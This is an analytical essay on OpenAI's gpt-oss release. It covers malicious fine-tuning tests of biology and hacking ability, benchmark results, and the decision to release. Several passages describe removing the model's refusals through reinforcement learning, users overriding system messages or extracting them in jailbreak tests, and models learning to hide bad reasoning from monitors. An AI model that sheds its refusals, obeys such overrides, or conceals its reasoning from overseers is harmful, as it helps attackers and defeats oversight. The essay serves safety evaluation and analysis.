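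TroubleshootingBench is also hard to date. Scientists had to write up their procedures, devise questions and check one another's work before the 12 specialists could take the test. That would have been a lot to do in the three weeks after 11 July, so OpenAI may have started earlier, perhaps even before the reviewers asked for more checks.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer* reproduced a 13 July post in which Yuchen Jin, an X user, said he had heard that OpenAI "realized a big issue just before release". He said he could not reveal the reason, which he called "frankly absurd". The post is weak evidence because he named no source, and he did not say whether the issue involved safety.

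In its later report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio disclosed that it had access to the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. Similar dates for the gpt-oss review would show whether the reviewers' advice could have prompted the postponement.

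## The biology test: training the model for misuse and measuring it

gpt-oss-120b was more capable in biology than in the other areas the Preparedness Framework tracks, as OpenAI reports in the model card, so biology was the likeliest reason to hold it back. The subject had also become more pressing during the delay. On 17 July, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent, the hosted product it treated as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason for testing the biological abilities of gpt-oss with particular care.

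The researchers wanted to know how capable the model could become, compared with existing models and human specialists, and how much capability an attacker could add after its release. They left the decision about releasing it to the SAG and OpenAI's leadership, who could also consider safeguards and how an attack might unfold.

### The attacker in the study

The study assumes a skilled attacker who knows machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on an existing one.

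It makes sense to focus on people who can modify a model but not build one, because they have the most to gain from a release. But they differ less in computing power from those who can build one than it sounds, because training gpt-oss-120b would itself have cost a seven-figure sum at rental prices. The imagined attacker mainly lacks OpenAI's expertise and data.

The High threshold in biology concerns help for people with only basic training, but such a capable attacker is still relevant because a skilled group could publish its altered weights for novices to use. Wallace and colleagues add that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data, so the results help to set an upper limit on what a novice could get from the model. They also point out that harmless training in general science could produce dangerous skills.

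OpenAI had better tools than most attackers would have. It used its most effective in-house reinforcement learning methods and the software it uses to train its own reasoning models. The researchers worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, set to its highest reasoning effort. They expected it to improve in particular subjects but not to change dramatically in general ability, because it had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

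OpenAI's researchers left out AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and they doubted that a little more training would change that. To avoid helping a real attacker, they published only a general description of their method and kept the altered weights private.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI first made an anti-refusal version of the model by running an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate for such requests fell to nearly 0%. With only slight adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

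Removing the safeguards did not make the model noticeably worse at science, so an attacker loses little by removing them. A noticeable decline would have provided some protection.

Other open-weight models have the same weakness. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with and without safeguards, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It measured how much each model's dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity increased when its safeguards were removed. The increase was greater in larger models, probably because they contain more knowledge that refusals can hide. gpt-oss-120b is well within that size range.

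Anti-refusal versions are also useful for testing hosted models, since an attacker might use a jailbreak to get around their refusals. OpenAI had already made such a version of ChatGPT agent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, gives results for both the expected launch version and a copy without refusals, called "railfree".

### Adding biological skill

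The anti-refusal version shows what an attacker can do with the abilities the model already has. OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning with web browsing and biology data to find out how far an attacker could extend those abilities.

The released gpt-oss can already use a browser, but the researchers trained it further to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results. In OpenAI's earlier work, browsing had substantially raised models' scores on tests of biological risk. Browsing also makes up for some of the knowledge a model lacks, which matters when a developer has tried to keep hazardous material out of its training data.

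The biology data combined published question sets with unpublished ones that OpenAI already had, including one it had made with Gryphon Scientific. The researchers added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors so that the model could practise finding them, as the outside reviewers had also wanted. They included browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and kept the anti-refusal data in the mixture.

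Some of this training closely resembled the tests that followed, which could inflate the model's scores. That would be a flaw in an ordinary evaluation, but it makes this test more cautious, because scoring below human specialists is stronger evidence of the model's limits if it has already practised on similar questions.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own. Two ask mostly about knowledge and two about finding mistakes in laboratory work.

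The long-form biorisk questions, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, cover five stages in creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The model writes a long answer, and another language model grades it against a detailed rubric. OpenAI checked this automatic grading against a biosecurity expert's judgment. Wallace and colleagues give an approximate human expert baseline of 20%. This is the only one of the four tests whose questions the released gpt-oss often refused to answer.

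The tacit knowledge test, also made with Gryphon Scientific, is multiple choice. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and seldom write down. Some questions have answers that a person could find only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Others depend on having tried a procedure. OpenAI gives two human baselines. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the consensus score, from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, was 80%. OpenAI has never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

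Each of ProtocolQA's 108 questions describes a published procedure containing a serious error, gives the result of carrying it out, and asks how to fix the procedure. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the original questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI made them harder by requiring short written answers. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience scored a median of 42% on the test.

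OpenAI also gives a higher human baseline of 54%. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus of the experts. The study's description is more plausible, because a consensus is much harder to identify when 19 people have written answers in their own words than when they have answered multiple-choice questions. The difference would matter if a model had scored close to 54%, but none did.

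TroubleshootingBench, the new test, requires the same kind of diagnosis. OpenAI chose the test's 52 unpublished procedures from more than 100 submissions and kept three questions for each. The 12 specialists who provided the human baseline answered one question for each procedure, and the models answered the same 52. The indicative threshold, the specialists' 80th-percentile score, was 36.4%. Because only 12 specialists took part, that figure depends largely on how well the third- or fourth-best happened to do.

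Models with a browser could have looked up some of the answers. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain them. For several of the tests in the model card, it also used software to flag suspicious searches, which staff then reviewed.

SecureBio contributed four more tests.

| SecureBio test | What it covers | Size and format in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratories | 101 questions without images; more than one answer can be right |
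| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Essential knowledge for working with particular pathogens chosen by experts | Text questions; more than one answer can be right |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods in molecular biology | 200 text questions; more than one answer can be right |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expertise that only a few specialists have | 70 open questions, marked against a list of points |

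SecureBio's *2025 in Review* explains that all the tests except the virology test are non-public. This makes it less likely that a model has learned the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the questions.

The study gives a human score for only one of the four tests, the virology test. Experts averaged 22% on the full version, which includes images. In the model card, OpenAI reports a human average of 40% on a virology test of 350 questions, so beating the average human means something different in each document.

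### The scores

The table shows the percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues' study. They tested the near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, whereas OpenAI used the release version for the model card. The researchers say the two versions have similar capabilities but that their scores are not exactly comparable.

| Model or group | Long-form biorisk questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
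|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with its refusals | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Anti-refusal version | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Anti-refusal version with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| MFT version, with browsing and extra biology data | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 without refusals, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | About 20 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | 42 (median), 54 (higher baseline) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

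After malicious fine-tuning, the model was strong on written knowledge. It scored more than three times as high as the experts on the long-form questions, and on tacit knowledge it beat the expert at the 80th percentile but not the expert consensus. The long-form result probably exaggerates its advantage over a specialist, because marking that rewards each relevant point favours a model that can write at length about everything it knows.

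The model was much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. On ProtocolQA it scored 28.2%, below even the median expert's score. On TroubleshootingBench it was almost 11 percentage points short of the threshold, a difference of five or six questions out of 52.

This weakness matters because laboratory experiments often fail for reasons that written instructions do not mention, and novices have little experience to help them work out why. A model that could reliably diagnose these failures would partly make up for that inexperience, so OpenAI had good reason to give these two tests a lot of weight.

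ProtocolQA is the firmer evidence of the two. A model with a true success rate of 26% would score between about 14% and 38% on TroubleshootingBench's 52 questions roughly 95% of the time, a range that just includes the threshold. The same calculation for ProtocolQA's 108 questions gives a range of about 20% to 37%, which is below both human baselines. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because the experts and the model answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores.

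### Lost refusals and new skill

The four versions of gpt-oss in the table make it possible to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of further training.

Removing refusals raised the model's score on the long-form questions from 0% to 62.5% without teaching it any more biology. Browsing and the extra data then added nine points. About seven-eighths of the final score therefore reflects ability already in the weights OpenAI was about to publish.

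Most of the improvement on the tacit knowledge test came from browsing. The score fell by one point when OpenAI removed the model's refusals, rose by more than eight points with browsing and barely changed with the extra biology data.

Scores improved least on the tests about laboratory mistakes. On ProtocolQA, the anti-refusal version scored four points lower than the original, perhaps by chance, and the fully trained version scored less than two points higher. On TroubleshootingBench, the fully trained version scored less than three points higher than the original.

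In the cybersecurity part of their study, Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the biology gains to anti-refusal training and browsing. An attacker with much less than a seven-figure budget could afford both, and could probably get close to OpenAI's worst case, at least on written knowledge.

The more demanding part of the training achieved little, which is somewhat reassuring for OpenAI. The extra biology data, which included the procedures with deliberate errors, raised the ProtocolQA score by 2.6 points and the TroubleshootingBench score by 1.1. Even with this data, the model was still worse than experts at this work. Adding the data made the estimate more credible because OpenAI had tried to fix the model's main weakness and failed.

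### The comparison with o3

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so o3 was a useful comparison. If gpt-oss could not match o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it was presumably below High too.

gpt-oss and o3 scored almost the same on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss was one point better, but the scores in their figure put o3 about one point ahead, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. o3 was clearly better at finding laboratory mistakes, scoring 11 points higher on ProtocolQA and between six and seven points higher on TroubleshootingBench.

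The results were closer on SecureBio's four tests. On average, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and somewhat better than the leading open-weight model SecureBio had for comparison. But SecureBio also gave the model longer design problems and tasks for AI agents, and its staff tested it manually. OpenAI reports that, on this wider evidence, the fine-tuned model was still below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

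o3 was not a very safe yardstick, however. METR described it as close to the High threshold, and on TroubleshootingBench it was only about two questions short of the indicative score. A model slightly weaker than o3 is therefore below the line by a modest margin.

The study also uses o3 to represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model. The researchers tested a version of o3 without refusals, because an attacker might jailbreak the public one or break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Compared with this baseline, gpt-oss gives attackers little they could not already get. But similar scores would not make the two models equally dangerous, because OpenAI can detect and block an attacker who uses o3.

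Wallace and colleagues have since reworded their conclusion. In their August 2025 abstract, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The findings in the two abstracts are the same, but the new wording replaces the reference to OpenAI's decision with a claim about harm, which the tests measured only indirectly.

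### Asking the model many times

An attacker can also improve a model's answers without training it, by using more computing power on each question. Wallace and colleagues tried a method called consensus, in which many copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer is chosen. This did not improve the score on the tacit knowledge test.

Consensus helps on questions that a model usually gets right. If a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among enough copies will almost always be right. If it answers another question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the vote will almost always be wrong. The model's average over the two questions is 50% with one copy and about 50% with a thousand.

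The flat result therefore suggests that many of the model's errors were consistent. It favoured a wrong answer on those questions, so asking again would not help.

This is useful evidence against one easy way of improving the model, but it covers only one use of repeated attempts. People troubleshooting an experiment can try several suggestions and see which one works, rather than accept the most popular one. A more relevant measure for them would be how often any of the model's first few answers contains the right diagnosis. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that having a second model choose the best of several attempts might have raised performance.

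### Halving the biology data

The researchers also looked at whether OpenAI had made gpt-oss safer by limiting what it learned. The company had removed hazardous documents with the filters it had used for GPT-4o and cut the material from several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about equally well on general tests but whose biology training data had not been reduced in the same way. If the reduction had worked, o4-mini should have been better at biology. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

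Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins". They see a possible benefit in this, because if halving the model's biology data did not hurt it, an attacker might gain little by training it on more.

The comparison can't prove either point because the two models differ in more than their biology data, and some other difference could have hidden an effect. A better experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on the reduced data, but that would be very expensive at this size.

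The result also doesn't show that filtering cannot work, because a model that sees half as many documents on a subject may still see every important fact many times. *Deep Ignorance*, a study described in *The Open-Weight Problem*, tested removing nearly all the relevant documents. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on data filtered to exclude material related to biological risk, scored close to random guessing on questions about it. gpt-oss-120b is far larger, so the method may not work as well at that scale, but the study suggests that OpenAI's approach was too mild.

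The same distinction makes the comparison less reassuring for OpenAI. An attacker might gain little by giving the model more of the kinds of biology text it had already seen, but more by giving it the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed altogether. Wallace and colleagues list the second approach among the ways an attacker could improve on their results, but they did not try it.

### Why the true ceiling may be higher

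Wallace and colleagues describe several ways in which they may have fallen short of the most the model can do.

The training dataset was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. Good data on specialised laboratory work are hard to find because experts have to write or check them. The errors that o3 inserted into practice procedures may differ from those that people make in the laboratory, which could help explain why the training improved the scores so little. A group with real laboratory records might do better.

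The model's tools were also simple. In biology it had a browser, while an attacker could add specialist software, combine several models or use a system that divides a project into parts and tracks progress. The researchers tried a wider range of techniques in cybersecurity but concentrated on reinforcement learning and browsing in biology, where they had most reason to worry.

This also weakens another reassurance in the model card, that a text-only model is of limited use in laboratory work that depends on sight. An attacker could partly get around this limitation by having another model describe images to it.

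Knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than reasoning. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining facts about the world, and reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows. Further pre-training would be the natural way to add facts. Browsing can supply some, but not those that aren't online, such as the hands-on details in TroubleshootingBench.

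These gaps all make the scores likely to understate the model's danger. OpenAI's superior training methods could have the opposite effect, since few attackers could match them in August 2025. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but OpenAI's advantage will shrink as better methods become public.

The tests are also mostly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work itself. OpenAI sensibly chose tasks that resemble the steps where it expects an attacker to get stuck, but succeeding at them is not the same as making a weapon. The researchers also note that the scores leave out practical matters such as how often a model invents facts. In OpenAI's general tests without browsing, gpt-oss-120b invented facts more often than o4-mini, and a novice would have trouble spotting the errors.

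The High threshold concerns what a model enables a novice to do, but no novices used the model in these tests. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer or fail to ask the right question. But a novice could also get more help than a score on single questions would indicate, by asking follow-up questions, reporting what happened in the laboratory and trying again.

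## The cybersecurity test and why training added little

Testers can measure hacking skill more directly than biology skill, because they can let a model attack a practice computer and see whether it gets in. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on such exercises, assuming the same well-funded attacker as in biology, but the training barely raised its scores.

Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from skilled attackers who use AI to run far more operations than their own staff could. They argue that this would require a model to do the attackers' work itself, not just help them write code. The tests therefore had the model work alone as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

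### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organiser hides a short piece of text, called the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a computer system. Players produce the flag to prove they have exploited the weakness. The flag might be on a server running a faulty web application, in an encrypted message, or inside a program that players have to take apart. OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions, including Google's, and an in-house expert sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels. A professional challenge requires at least two linked steps, and players cannot solve it by copying a textbook example.

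A cyber range is a simulated network. The model receives a goal and has to explore the machines, find weaknesses and combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. OpenAI used five ranges and rated four of them easy and one medium. In the medium one, the model had to move through several machines belonging to an online shop.

Both kinds of test are easier than a real attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a later coding model, capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along routes the designers planned. The ranges have no defenders who might notice an intruder, and they have less clutter than a network in everyday use.

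Low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot break into an undefended practice network is unlikely to break into a defended one, but success on the practice network doesn't show whether it could. Wallace and colleagues had no measured human baseline, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

### How OpenAI trained the model

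OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 challenges, made up of the high-school and college sets and some it had not sorted by difficulty. It kept the professional challenges for the final test. To decide when to stop training, the researchers checked the model's progress on Cybench, a public set of challenges, after removing those that overlapped with their own. This check guards against training so long that the model gets better at its practice problems and worse at new ones.

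The model had a terminal with common security tools, and a web browser. Because the challenges were public, it could have looked up the solutions. The researchers had o3 search several times for websites with solutions or the challenges' source code, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked pages that contained a flag or, in most cases, a challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

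Without these blocks, the test would have measured how well the model could search for answers. But the researchers blocked whole sites, and some of these may also have contained general security advice that a real attacker could read, so the test may understate the value of browsing.

### The scores

OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the percentage of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. A model can score high on this measure even if many of its attempts fail. If OpenAI estimated pass@12 by drawing 12 of the 16 runs at random, a challenge that the model solved only once would count as 75% solved, and one that it solved twice as 95%.

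On the professional challenges, the maliciously fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss-120b, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3. That gap is also small for such a noisy test, and OpenAI describes the two models' results as comparable.

Whether gpt-oss could match o3 matters less in cybersecurity than in biology, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below the High threshold in cybersecurity. The study also compared gpt-oss only with o3 in this area. Wallace and colleagues did not test Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking or DeepSeek's R1 on these tasks, so the results indicate how capable gpt-oss was but not how much it added to what attackers could already download.

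No model, including o3, solved any of the five ranges without hints. OpenAI also ran the ranges with hints that gave a rough plan of attack, but its two documents report the results differently. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one model sometimes succeeded with them. In the model card, OpenAI reports that no model solved any range, with or without hints. OpenAI used slightly different versions of gpt-oss for the two documents, which might account for the difference, but neither document explains it.

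The unaided score matters more for the High threshold, which concerns whole operations that a model carries out by itself. But when every model scores zero, the test cannot detect smaller improvements, so training might have brought gpt-oss from hopeless to nearly successful without changing its score. The hinted runs could have revealed such progress, but the published accounts of them conflict. The hinted runs are also relevant to a more ordinary danger, since a model that can follow a rough plan would be useful to a person who can write one.

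### Why the model improved so little

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Wallace and colleagues report that neither helped in cybersecurity.

The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. This is not especially reassuring, because it means the model's safeguards did not limit what it could do on these tasks, and anyone who downloaded the ordinary version would have almost all of the ability that OpenAI measured.

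Browsing made little difference because the model seldom used it. Even after OpenAI had trained it to solve challenges with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs. Browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of runs. OpenAI got these figures by using another model to classify the runs.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools would let a command run, wasted time on slow commands and formatted its tool calls incorrectly. In the ranges, it used the hints too little. It also dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed the flag. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security exercises did not correct these mistakes, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent.

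This explanation is convincing for the capture-the-flag challenges but less complete for the ranges. OpenAI trained the model only on self-contained challenges and then tested it on whole networks, but a determined attacker could build practice networks and train on those. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws.

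Results from later models support the diagnosis. GPT-5 failed all four of the ranges that OpenAI kept in its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published that November, reports that the new coding model passed all four. OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to the model's ability to stay on course in long tasks by condensing its earlier work when it runs out of room. The security company Irregular tested the same model without fully using this feature and found it no better at hacking than GPT-5. Irregular used different challenges, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a general ability to sustain long tasks mattered more than specialist knowledge.

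If so, an attacker might do better to improve gpt-oss as an agent than to teach it more about hacking. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which more elaborate scaffolding improved models' performance. Anyone who has the weights can add such scaffolding at any time.

### Imitation and choosing between steps

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning. They had an internal predecessor of o3 attempt some of the training challenges, kept the successful runs and trained gpt-oss to reproduce them. In a variation, gpt-oss first reworded the examples to make them more like its own writing. Neither method improved gpt-oss's performance.

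Letting the model choose among several possible next steps, a method prompted by the outside review, helped only slightly. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that none would bring gpt-oss up to o3's level.

### How many attempts an attacker would need

An attacker can also keep trying. Pass@k is the percentage of challenges a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it rises as k grows. The researchers wanted to know how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach a pass@k of 75% on the professional challenges.

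If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and did not depend on the others, the chance that all k attempts fail would be (1 − p)^k. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so a tenth attempt usually adds less than a second. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this with an extra number, α:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

The attempts are independent when α is 1. When α is lower, k attempts are equivalent to only k^α independent ones, so if α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones.

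The researchers fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They do not report the fitted values of p and α. The caption to their graph gives the target as 50%, but the main text and the appendix give 75%.

The table shows how much depends on α. Its numbers do not come from the study. They are for a hypothetical model with a 10% chance of success on a single attempt (p = 0.1).

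| α | Score after 12 attempts | Attempts needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | about 13 |
| 0.5 | 31% | about 173 |
| 0.4 | 25% | about 628 |

In the last two rows, the scores after 12 attempts differ by only six points, but one model needs more than three times as many attempts as the other to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues warn that the margins of error in their cybersecurity tests can be several points wide, so their figure of 367 could easily be off by a factor of two or more. If they fitted the curve to the 16 runs per challenge that OpenAI describes in the model card, they were also extrapolating to more than 20 times as many attempts as they had observed.

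Another weakness of the formula is that it treats all the challenges as equally hard, so its result approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. In practice, a model may solve some challenges almost every time and others never. If gpt-oss could never solve 30% of the professional challenges, it could not reach 75%, however many attempts it made. The researchers themselves call the estimate naive, and it is best read as hundreds of attempts rather than dozens.

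Needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, because repeated failures could alert the defenders. But a well-resourced group searching for flaws in open-source software can download the code and test it on its own machines, where nobody will notice the failures. It can run many attempts at once, and it needs only one to succeed. The retry estimate is therefore much less reassuring about the discovery of useful vulnerabilities, which the High threshold covers along with whole operations.

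All these results date from mid-2025, and AI models have since become far better at hacking. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex could solve all five ranges that gpt-oss and o3 had failed to solve, succeeding at least once in 16 attempts at each. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. That range had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in.

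## The decision to release on 5 August 2025

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Altman posted "gpt-oss is out" at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 5 August. The July postponement had lasted 25 days. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the model stayed below the High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and that it gave attackers little they could not get from open-weight models already available. The first argument relies on a comparison with o3, which was itself near the threshold in biology, and the second relies partly on models that rivals published during the delay.

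### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published both sizes of gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the models with few conditions, and added a usage policy. Both models read and write only text. The smaller one runs on many ordinary laptops, while the larger needs a data-centre processor or a very powerful desktop computer. The larger model needs little computation for its size because it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each word fragment it processes.

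OpenAI had arranged for copies of the models to spread quickly. Cloud companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare were ready to offer them, and Microsoft also brought a version of the smaller model to Windows. OpenAI published guides to fine-tuning the models.

OpenAI rated the larger model close to o4-mini on general reasoning. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company declined to publish such comparisons with Chinese open-weight models and told reporters that others could run them. But OpenAI did publish biology comparisons with three Chinese models. Strong results from rivals made gpt-oss look safer to release on a biology test, whereas they would have made it look less impressive on a general one.

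### The safety claims on release day

Altman wrote that OpenAI had worked hard on the most serious safety problems, "especially around biosecurity", and that he expected the model to do far more good than harm. He gave health as an example of the good, saying that gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 on difficult health questions. He also argued that people should be able to control and modify their own AI. Altman did not mention the July postponement or the results of the additional tests in the statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

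In its announcement, OpenAI promised developers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". This was fair with regard to how often the unmodified models refused harmful requests, but not with regard to the safeguards around them. OpenAI was more careful in the model card, where it warned that some developers would have to add their own safeguards to match those of its hosted products.

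OpenAI also opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, and promised to publish the results as a set of tests for other developers to use. The contest could improve later models, but it came too late to affect the decision to release gpt-oss-20b. It did bring some attention to this smaller model, which OpenAI had not maliciously fine-tuned.

### Built-in safeguards and their weak points

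Besides filtering the training data, OpenAI had used deliberative alignment, the method it used for o3, to train the models to refuse harmful requests by reasoning about written safety rules before answering. On a deliberately hard set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers more often than o4-mini in nine of 11 categories and equally often in one. In the remaining category, requests about violent crime and similar wrongdoing, it gave safe answers 82% of the time and o4-mini 85%. OpenAI mentions this shortfall in the text of the model card only for the smaller model, but the card's table shows it for both.

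The models were weaker at following the instructions of whoever runs them. A company that builds a service on a language model usually controls it with a system message, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize the system message over instructions from a developer using the service, and the developer's instructions over the user's. It then tested whether users could override that order.

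| Test (percentage of attempts the model handled correctly) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests about non-violent crime despite a known jailbreak | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting a user who tries to override the system message | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer has forbidden | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
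| Protecting a password in the system message | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |

Users overrode the system message in 22% of attempts on the larger model and 36% on the smaller one, compared with 8% for o4-mini. OpenAI says it does not know why. The weakness matters more in an open-weight model because the system message is one of the main controls available to a company that runs the model on its own machines. OpenAI concedes that such a company may be less able to block jailbreaks with system messages than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It suggests fine-tuning the model further, which a small business may not have the skill to do.

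The models are also weak on accuracy. Without a web browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions wrong in a test of short factual queries, and gpt-oss-20b answered 91% wrong. o4-mini did little better, at 75%, but on questions about people it got 36% wrong, compared with 49% for gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI also left the models' written reasoning unfiltered, hoping that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. It had found that a model penalised for bad thoughts during training can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Because the unfiltered reasoning can contain invented or harmful material, OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

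None of these weaknesses counted towards a High rating, which concerns what a model can do once an attacker has removed its safeguards. The weaknesses affect the many people who will use gpt-oss unmodified, through services that OpenAI does not supervise.

### The absolute-risk argument

The SAG reviewed the malicious fine-tuning results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training software. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions. For gpt-oss, it published extensive test results and the SAG's conclusion, but did not explain how the group weighed the results or say whether anyone disagreed.

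The decision was probably based on the study's comparison of the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. In April, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had judged that o3 was below the High capability threshold in every tracked category, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better overall.

This leaves plenty of room for error in cybersecurity, where o3 was far from the threshold, but very little in biology. When OpenAI released o3, it wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected models to cross that line in the near future. It also found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered this a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal.

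A later correction slightly helps OpenAI's case. In April, a version of o3 with a browser and without refusals had scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert. OpenAI then removed more of the ways a model could look up answers, and o3's score fell below the median. So o3, the model used for comparison, was somewhat further from expert level than the SAG had reason to think when it rated o3.

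But a borderline rating is safer for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. OpenAI ran extra safeguards on o3 although its framework did not require them, and it could have tightened them if the rating had proved wrong. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, so any mistake in o3's April rating carried over to a model that OpenAI could not correct after release.

### Why ChatGPT agent was High and gpt-oss was not

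On 17 July, six days after the July postponement, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precaution because ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable than models already close to the High threshold. It added that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model over the threshold.

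ChatGPT agent's scores did not clearly show High capability. It did no better than earlier models on a virology test and fell short of the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge. It scored higher than the other models on ProtocolQA but still below the median expert.

OpenAI rated gpt-oss lower than ChatGPT agent. According to the model card, gpt-oss-120b was strong on written biology but did not reach the indicative thresholds for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. That result alone cannot explain the lower rating, because ChatGPT agent had also fallen short of the experts on ProtocolQA, a similar test, and OpenAI still treated it as High.

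The best defence of the SAG's conclusion is that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 in a way that gpt-oss was not. SecureBio tested the agent on ten difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged one and a half. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference, but its virologists also found that the agent was better at locating obscure publications and could handle several linked requests at once. In SecureBio's wider assessment of gpt-oss, the fine-tuned model fell short of o3. If the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss was below it.

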